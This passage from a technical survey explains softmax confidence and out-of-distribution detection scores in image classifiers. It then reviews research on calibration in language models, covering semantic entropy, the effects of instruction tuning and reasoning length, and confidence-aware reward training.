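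High confidence far from the training data is avoidable. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from stored training points, so all labels become equally likely far from those points. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because attention and normalization are not piecewise linear. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues tried a training method that pushes the probabilities towards equality on noise images and on the nearby variants that make the network most confident. It raised the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98. For CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85.

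### Why confidence often falls anyway

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on house numbers. Confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that let through 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also let through 78% of the house numbers. The AUROC was 0.97 for a network trained on digits and tested on pictures of clothing, but only 0.71 for a CIFAR-100 network tested on house numbers.

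Still, these results are well above chance, although the training loss never rewards low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, put the usual range of AUROCs at 0.75 to 0.99 and note that methods built to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They offer two explanations, both of which concern the last layer. That layer multiplies the features φ by a weight vector wᵢ for each label, so apart from a small offset each logit is

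zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the features and the weight vector. Confidence therefore depends on how strong the features are and on how well they line up with one label.

Softmax confidence may be lower on unfamiliar inputs because training spaces the last layer's weight vectors evenly and gathers the training images in tight clusters around them. With three labels, the vectors are about 120 degrees apart. If each vector has length 1 and a familiar cat picture has features of length 4 pointing along the cat vector, the logits are 4, −2 and −2, and the confidence is 0.995. An unfamiliar input with equally strong features halfway between cat and fox gets logits of 2, 2 and −4, and a confidence of 0.50. To test whether the spacing matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of digit with the last layer frozen in various arrangements. All the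 networks labelled about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but confidence separated digits from clothing well only when the vectors were evenly spaced or free to move during training.

The other explanation is that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its own labels. An unfamiliar picture rarely contains these features at full strength or in the usual combinations. If the features point along the cat vector but have length 1 instead of 4, the logits are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the confidence drops to 0.69. Pearce and colleagues checked this by feeding more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns, each 9 pixels by 9, to a network trained on shrunken digits. The patterns with the highest confidence all contained noisy traces of digits. This explanation is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because scaling up an input strengthens its features, while most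 unfamiliar pictures have weaker features.

The two mechanisms fail under several conditions. In simple problems with few input variables, the network has little to filter, and the most obvious outliers are magnified versions of ordinary examples. If the training classes overlap, some familiar inputs rightly get low confidence, so unfamiliar ones no longer stand out. An unfamiliar input may also contain strong distinguishing features, or its features may coincide with those of a familiar input, in which case no score computed from the features can separate the two.

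Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each cause matters by training a ResNet on each of five small image datasets and using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, and a score based on the density of the training features had 0.926. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to confident extrapolation and class overlap. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap between the density score and a perfect AUROC of 1, to coinciding features, though this gap also includes any weakness in the density score. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, entropy averaged 0.995, but the datasets in that test were very different from each other, including satellite images, pets and bean leaves.

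An engineer cannot count on softmax confidence to filter out even pure noise. In *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021) found that confidence fell on unfamiliar data in nearly all their tests, but a ResNet trained on digits approached 100% confidence on both pure noise and images of a single shade. They also found that the same drop in confidence can accompany very different drops in accuracy. They trained BERT, a language model, to sort newsgroup posts. At an average confidence of 0.87, it was right 59% of the time on familiar kinds of post with random words swapped in, and 7% of the time on posts from new groups.

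### The main anomaly scores

Researchers call the task of separating inputs like the training data from all others out-of-distribution detection. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the usual baseline in 2016, which is to flag inputs with a low maximum softmax probability. Two popular alternatives use the same logits but skip the softmax. One is the largest logit, and the other is the energy score, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives as

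E(x) = −T ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

with the temperature T usually set to 1. Higher energy is meant to indicate a less familiar input. Here are the three scores for two sets of logits, with signs chosen so that a higher value means more unusual:

| Score | Formula | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Maximum logit | −maxᵢ zᵢ | −2 | −12 |
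| Energy | −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | −2.41 | −12.41 |

The two inputs have identical softmax probabilities, but the second looks much more familiar on the other two scores. At T = 1, the logarithm of softmax confidence equals the largest logit plus the energy. This sum is −0.41 for both inputs, because adding the same amount to every logit raises the largest logit and lowers the energy by that amount.

Experiments are needed to tell whether that amount is related to familiarity. The usual training loss stays the same when all the logits for an image shift together, so it doesn't directly make the shift informative. If the weight vectors are evenly spaced, as Pearce and colleagues roughly found, the logits for any input add up to nearly zero, so they can hardly shift together at all. But the maximum logit and softmax confidence can also differ for other reasons. With many labels, a clear photograph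 of a dog may have high logits for several breeds, which gives it a low softmax confidence but a high maximum logit. This may be why the maximum logit consistently beat softmax confidence on large, difficult image datasets, according to a result cited in *VOLTA* (2026).

Scores based on features need some of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance treats the training features of each class as a cloud with mean μ꜀ and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and takes the distance to the nearest mean:

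s(x) = min꜀ (φ(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ꜀)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second. *MM++* (2026) reviews variants of the score, including one that subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all classes together and another that first scales every feature vector to the same length.

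Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't need class labels. Instead of using a classifier's features, it trains a network φ to map the normal training data close to a fixed point c, by minimizing

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

plus a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖², and a threshold on this distance draws a hypersphere around the normal data. (Some agents use it to decide when to ask for help.) The obvious danger is that the network learns to send every input to c, which would make the loss zero and the score useless. To prevent the simplest versions of this, the designers removed the constant offsets from the layers and chose a centre that the network cannot reach by setting its weights to zero.

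Feature scores can in principle detect unfamiliar inputs that logit scores cannot. A network's last layer may turn 2,048 features into ten logits, so the features can change while all ten logits stay the same, and no score computed from the logits can detect that change. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot shared by softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy. In the same benchmarks, however, feature scores varied most between convolutional networks and transformers, while logit scores were the most consistent.

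### FD-Shifts and the detection of wrong answers

Engineers usually install anomaly detectors to catch more of a classifier's wrong answers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticize researchers for instead testing whether the detectors recognize images from a dataset the classifier wasn't trained on. Under that test, a detector loses points for flagging a familiar image that the classifier got wrong, and for passing an altered image that the classifier got right.

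The FD-Shifts benchmark tests how well 13 scores detect a classifier's actual errors. It covers six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. The test images include familiar ones, corrupted ones, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The benchmark measures each score by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among predictions accepted above a confidence cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The results are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The classifier's answers for new classes are always wrong, so the test there is whether the new images rank below the familiar ones that it got right.

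These are the results for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 |

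Softmax confidence did best whenever a correct answer was possible, and on new subtypes its score was less than half that of the Mahalanobis distance (lower is better). The anomaly scores led only on new classes, and only by a small margin. Across all the datasets, no method from the literature beat softmax confidence over the whole range of failures, counting the version averaged over dropout passes as softmax. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that dedicated out-of-distribution scores have an advantage mainly for new classes from a very different setting. Their results don't fully fit that conclusion, since the Mahalanobis distance came last on house numbers and first on the more closely related CIFAR-10 classes.

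They also found that rounding often lowers the baseline's measured performance. A computer that stores numbers in the usual 32 bits rounds a probability of 0.99999999 to exactly 1. This happened to 82% of the Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10, so those predictions could not be ranked against each other. Softmax confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.859 in 32 bits and 0.949 in 64 bits. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also avoids most of the rounding. Some published improvements over softmax confidence may therefore be partly due to rounding in the baseline.

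AURC rises unevenly as a wrong prediction moves up the confidence ranking, a flaw that members of the same group later pointed out. Take four predictions, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the AURC is 0.06. Moving it up to third, second and first place in confidence raises the AURC to 0.15, 0.27 and 0.52, so the last step adds far more than the others. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones. The values for the same four positions are then 0.06, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.25, which rise in equal steps. The new measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

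The main result of FD-Shifts seems to hold after the change. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, applied both measures to a larger set of scores and grouped the scores they could not distinguish statistically. Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities performed best at catching errors on familiar data, for both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers.

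### What do out-of-distribution detectors measure?

Models can classify unusual inputs correctly and misclassify ordinary ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that detectors based on a robot model's internal features gave very uneven results across test suites, and links this to successful runs also straying from the training data. In *Beyond a Single Signal*, Ray (2026) altered a dataset for predicting people's incomes so that a hidden inheritance changes the correct answer for some people but not their recorded age, education or working hours. Any score computed from these records alone would be the same with or without the inheritance.

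*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li and colleagues, argues that the usual detectors do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Logit scores measure doubt about which known label to assign. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably have several labels, so the network is uncertain about them even though they come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images also often pass as familiar. Across 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

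Feature scores fail when the network has not learned to tell a new class from a known one, as in the earlier example of the fox. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the features of dogs and cats nearly coincided, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Even when the features do differ, a detector may weight them badly. On ImageNet models, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset hurt with others, so an engineer can't select them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear. The improvement from selecting directions also suggests that some of the error Pearce and colleagues attributed to coinciding features came from a poorly weighted distance.

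The obvious fixes also had limited success. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on outliers improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10 points. Adding an "anything else" label worked only for things similar to that label's training examples. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even a classifier trained on examples of both ImageNet and a set of related new classes, using features from the largest model tested, still had an error of over 5 points in telling them apart.

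Even a perfect model of the training data does not guarantee the best anomaly score. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width around 2. Under a perfect model of the familiar values, the anomaly score rises with distance from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring larger numbers as more anomalous gives 0.92. If the unfamiliar values had centred on −2, this second rule would have scored 0.08 and the perfect model still 0.86. Someone who doesn't know which way the data will shift may therefore sensibly choose the perfect model. The example shows that no score is best for every shift, but not that detectors of this kind are misconceived.

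Part of the disagreement is about what users want. A hospital that changes scanners would rather have a classifier that keeps working than one that flags every new image, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Training a network to give the same answer despite such changes tends to remove the signal needed to detect altered inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, includes a test in which altered pictures of known classes count as familiar and only new classes count as unfamiliar. All the methods it tested had serious difficulty with this.

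Mistakes in building the tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model had been trained on office memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar, so the detector was correct to rate them as familiar. After the model was retrained without memos, the detector's AUROC was 0.911, and a plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937. Balachandran's check for this error flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, and that pair appears to be hard for other reasons. The error therefore does not explain the results of Li and colleagues.

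The corrected experiments partly support them. In 19 settings without the error, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar class could pick it out with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data did as well. The inputs contained the information needed to recognise the unfamiliar class, but nothing in the familiar data indicated where to look for it. On the documents, though, the gap was often small. With memos held out, the classifier scored 0.985 and a detector fitted only to familiar data still scored 0.937.

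### Choosing and combining scores

If the best score depends on the model and the shift, researchers can try to predict which score will suit a given model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between labels did best on near datasets, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on more distant ones. For Vision Transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a few main directions reconstruct the features.

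They then tried to choose scores without any unfamiliar data. Their program uses eight measurements of how tightly and evenly a network's training features cluster by class. It learned which scores suit which measurements from one convolutional design, VGG-13, then picked a shortlist for another, ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist cut the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. This partly answers the complaint that one cannot choose a detector in advance. But an engineer would still have to pick one score from the shortlist, and even the ideal choice among existing scores may detect a particular shift badly.

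The other response is to combine scores. Li and colleagues found that adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence helped for some models and datasets but not consistently. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a much steadier gain in detecting wrong answers. They add a measure of how typical the features are for the predicted class, using the part of the features that lies outside the main pattern of the training data. Across five networks, the combination matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests, and they set all its parameters on familiar data. It helped most where softmax confidence had been poor, notably on collections of difficult natural photographs, and added little where softmax already ranked errors well. Ray's detector combines eight signals and had the highest average AUROC on 11 of 12 kinds of anomaly. But it selects its signals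 anew for each test set, so a detector that has to run unchanged may do worse.

Other recent results give little reason to expect one score to be best at every task. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier careful comparisons that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite two medical benchmarks whose results seem to conflict but can both be right, because they test for different things. The first tests for wrong answers, and no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure. The second tests for foreign images, and feature scores did best.

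Good results on standard benchmarks may not carry over to specialised data either. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) found that detectors that do well on CIFAR and ImageNet get worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical scans or industrial inspection. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tested whether scores could detect a change in operating conditions from machine sensor readings. Classifier confidence had an average AUROC of 0.528, barely better than guessing. Scoring readings by their distance from typical patterns in the training data raised this to 0.666, but a threshold that caught 95% of the changed readings would also have flagged 72% of the normal ones.

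## Can a language model's token probabilities or stated confidence be trusted?

A language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens, so its softmax confidence applies only to the next token, while the person asking a question wants to know how likely the whole answer is to be true. Several numbers can be used to estimate that probability, and most of them rank right answers above wrong ones better than chance. In the chat models people use, these estimates are usually higher than the model's real accuracy. Training with a suitable reward can bring them close to it, though much less reliably on unfamiliar questions.

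### Token probability, agreement and stated percentages

A language model writes its answer s to a question x one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(s | x) = Πᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers score lower. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35. Engineers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.9 in this example when converted back to a probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

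Neither a language model's token probabilities nor its stated confidence is the probability that its answer is true. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give a probability of 0.40 to "Paris", 0.30 to "It's Paris", 0.25 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.05 to everything else. The most likely wording gets only 0.40, although the three wordings make the same claim and total 0.95. Token probabilities can also be misleadingly high. After "Neil Arm", the next token will almost certainly be "strong", whether or not Armstrong is the right answer. Models are also trained to predict text, so a misconception can get a high probability just because people often write it.

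Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the whole answer is a single letter. Many calibration studies use such questions, but their results may not hold for a paragraph of prose.

A second way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This avoids the wording problem if a person or another model can tell which answers mean the same thing. The model has to generate a new answer for each sample, and the result depends on the sampling temperature, the same T that divides the logits in temperature scaling. If a model answers with a single token and chooses Paris 70% of the time and Lyon 30% at T = 1, it will choose Paris 84% of the time at T = 0.5, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

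The third way is to ask the model for a percentage. This requires only one reply and no access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. But the model generates the percentage as text, and learning to predict what people write does not tie that figure to the model's own accuracy. In a hybrid method called P(True), the user shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "true".

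### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure agreement among a model's answers with a score they call semantic entropy. Their program samples ten answers and groups them into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if a second language model judges that each implies the other. The program applies the entropy formula to these clusters instead of the individual answers. In the simplest version, a cluster's probability is its share of the samples.

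Suppose that seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats

and it stays at 0.61 however much the wording varies. If all ten sentences were different, an entropy computed over the sentences would be ln 10, or 2.30, the same as for ten different cities.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean Paris | 0 |
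| Seven mean Paris, three mean Lyon | 0.61 |
| Five mean Paris, five mean Lyon | 0.69 |
| Each names a different city | 2.30 |
| All mean Lyon | 0 |

The last row shows the method's main limitation. Semantic entropy measures variation between answers, so a mistake that the model repeats every time scores the same as a correct answer it repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

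Many mistakes are evidently inconsistent. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, from trivia to biomedicine, semantic entropy separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over token sequences and 0.698 for P(True). The wrong answers included consistent ones, which semantic entropy cannot detect. The tests used open-weight models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2 Chat. In a model that makes fewer random mistakes, consistent mistakes might make up a larger share of the total.

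The clustering can also go wrong. One of the models, asked when a satellite television service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ simply in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered every question three more times. On 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, this ranked false claims above true ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. (The method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the network's internal activations.)

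In long answers, one false claim can make the next look more certain. If a model writing a biography names the wrong university, it continues from that text, and its guesses about the degree may agree with each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The follow-on claims were also far more common, at 10,900 against 2,858. A fixed entropy threshold would therefore miss more of the follow-on claims. However, the comparison covers only false claims. If entropy also falls on true claims late in an answer, it could still rank false claims above true ones as well as before.

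### Base models and what later training does to them

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often with reinforcement learning. By 2023 several groups, including OpenAI in its technical report on GPT-4, had reported that base models were fairly well calibrated and that the later training made their calibration worse.

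Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the finding from single tokens to meanings. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, although they got many more questions wrong.

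Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers fall in the largest group, that group is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording in the group would reduce the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. Their assumption that training finds these adjustments is less certain. It requires the network to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. To test this, they trained small add-on networks to make that prediction for Qwen2.5 models. The models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

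Reinforcement learning removes this pressure towards calibration. If, across a group of questions, the best guess is right 70% of the time and the runner-up 30%, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives those two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, a model that samples from those probabilities earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average, while one that always gives the best guess earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the best guess towards 1, although that guess is still right only 70% of the time.

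Results from one family of models fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example conversations with the ordinary loss, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The third was badly miscalibrated and did worse than the other two.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked whether the chat format was to blame instead. This format wraps each message in markers that show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE):

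| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Most of the loss of calibration came from instruction tuning, and the chat format added a little more. Accuracy still rose, by 3.7 percentage points with the tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format. "Instruction tuning" here means everything the developers did after the base model, so the experiment can't show which stage was responsible. Calibration also differed widely between models. Llama 3.1 (70B) after instruction tuning was about as well calibrated as the base version of Gemma 3 (27B).

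Base models state poorly calibrated percentages, even though their token probabilities are well calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same models how likely each option was to be correct, the base models' expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.39 for stated percentages and 0.10 for P(True). For instruction-tuned models with the chat format, the averages were 0.61 and 0.29.

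### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. On MMLU, average confidence across the six models was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of up to 26% comes from the verbal-scale result. The effect was usually smaller on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), but still present on average. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed differences of 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

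This result may be surprising, since chat models are known for agreeing with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats its own reply as evidence, on the reasoning that it would have answered something else if it had not been confident. That inference may be sound in normal use, but in the MMLU experiment the researchers inserted the replies. They used each of the four options in turn, so three of every four "own" answers were wrong, and many were answers the model would never have chosen. The MMLU figures may therefore overstate the effect in ordinary conversations.

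The proposed remedy is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for the model's confidence in it. This reduced the ECE in nearly every case, but it left a lot of overconfidence. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Because most of the options tested were wrong, anything that lowers confidence in all of them will also lower the ECE. Plots of the individual scores showed no clear separation between right and wrong answers in either format, so the remedy may do little for someone who needs to know which answers to recheck.

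### Difficulty and rounding

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the stated confidence of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Across all eleven, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%.

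The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, so these errors offset each other in the average. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models stated 34% for a one-year margin, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for a 20-year margin, when it was 92%.

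Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s, and it doesn't need a psychological explanation. A model that always states 60% confidence will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues measured how close each model came to this pattern by how much its overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of about 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it adjusts fully for difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996.

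| LifeEval results (averages) | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the guess is within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise of overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Answers stated as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The reasoning models guessed only slightly better than the chat models but were much better calibrated. The two groups also differ in size and training, so the comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, is more informative. R1, the reasoning model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3. However, LifeEval suits reasoning models unusually well, since a model that has memorized the life tables can calculate the probability from them.

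Like people, the models often round their stated confidence to multiples of 5%. This can't explain much of the miscalibration, because rounding to the nearest 5% moves a figure by 2.5 points at most. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of its answers and had a lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rounded 49%. Rounding matters more when a confidence threshold decides which answers to recheck. If a model states only 85, 90 or 95%, a clinic that wants to recheck the most doubtful twentieth of the model's answers may find that even the lowest cut-off selects too many.

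Token probabilities are rarely round numbers, but they are a poor substitute for stated confidence in models that reason before answering. If the chain of thought ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model will give the token C a probability near 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned a full comparison of the two measures and ran into this problem. In the three models whose token probabilities they could examine, the probabilities were mostly higher than the stated confidence and often slightly worse calibrated.

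### Does longer reasoning help?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration improves as the chain of thought unfolds. But forcing the models to continue by adding the word "Wait" at the end did not necessarily improve calibration any further. An operator therefore can't tell from a comparison of reasoning models with chat models whether to let a given model reason for longer. The models also rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

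*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well language models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made the models more overconfident. The reasoning models were 48.7% accurate, while models that could search for evidence were 89.3% accurate.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the model's average confidence. Between the lowest and highest levels of effort, the ECE rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers with more reasoning. Whether calibration got worse overall depends on the excluded questions, where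 higher confidence may have been justified.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these comparisons, eleven in all, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model estimated statistics such as the share of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness, and gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. More effort made the ranges wider but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value. Model size mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

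Comparisons across effort levels also need care because the questions a model answers can differ between levels. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort. Its low-effort answers looked more accurate partly because the questions it left unanswered were harder.

In a small follow-up, Hobor and colleagues let some of the models search the web, and accuracy fell overall. This seems to contradict Lacombe and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Lacombe and colleagues asked how confident experts are in claims about the climate, which published reports state, so a search can find the answer. Hobor and colleagues deliberately asked for unpublished figures they had computed from raw data, so a search could return only related numbers.

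They corrected the narrow ranges with conformal prediction, which, like temperature scaling, fits one number to labelled cases. For 30% of the answers, they divided the error of each estimate by the width w of its stated range. They then found a value q such that about 95% of these ratios were at or below it, and replaced each range in the other 70% with the estimate plus or minus q · w. If a model states 32% with a range from 30 to 34, w is 4, and a q of 2.5 gives a new range from 22 to 42. After this correction, most models' ranges contained the correct value close to 95% of the time. They fitted q separately for each model, effort level and dataset, so a new kind of question would need new labelled answers.

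These results give little reason to expect that a larger reasoning budget will make a model's confidence more reliable. Reasoning can even make agreement among samples a worse measure of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through GSM8K problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest majority. If 35 of 50 chains of thought end in the same number, the measured confidence is 0.70, although such answers may be right nearly every time.

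### Training against a scoring rule

If a model earns a reward only for right answers, the percentage it states makes no difference to the reward. The obvious repair is to include that percentage. A method called RLCR, which Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence c from the reward for correctness z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

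R = z − (c − z)²

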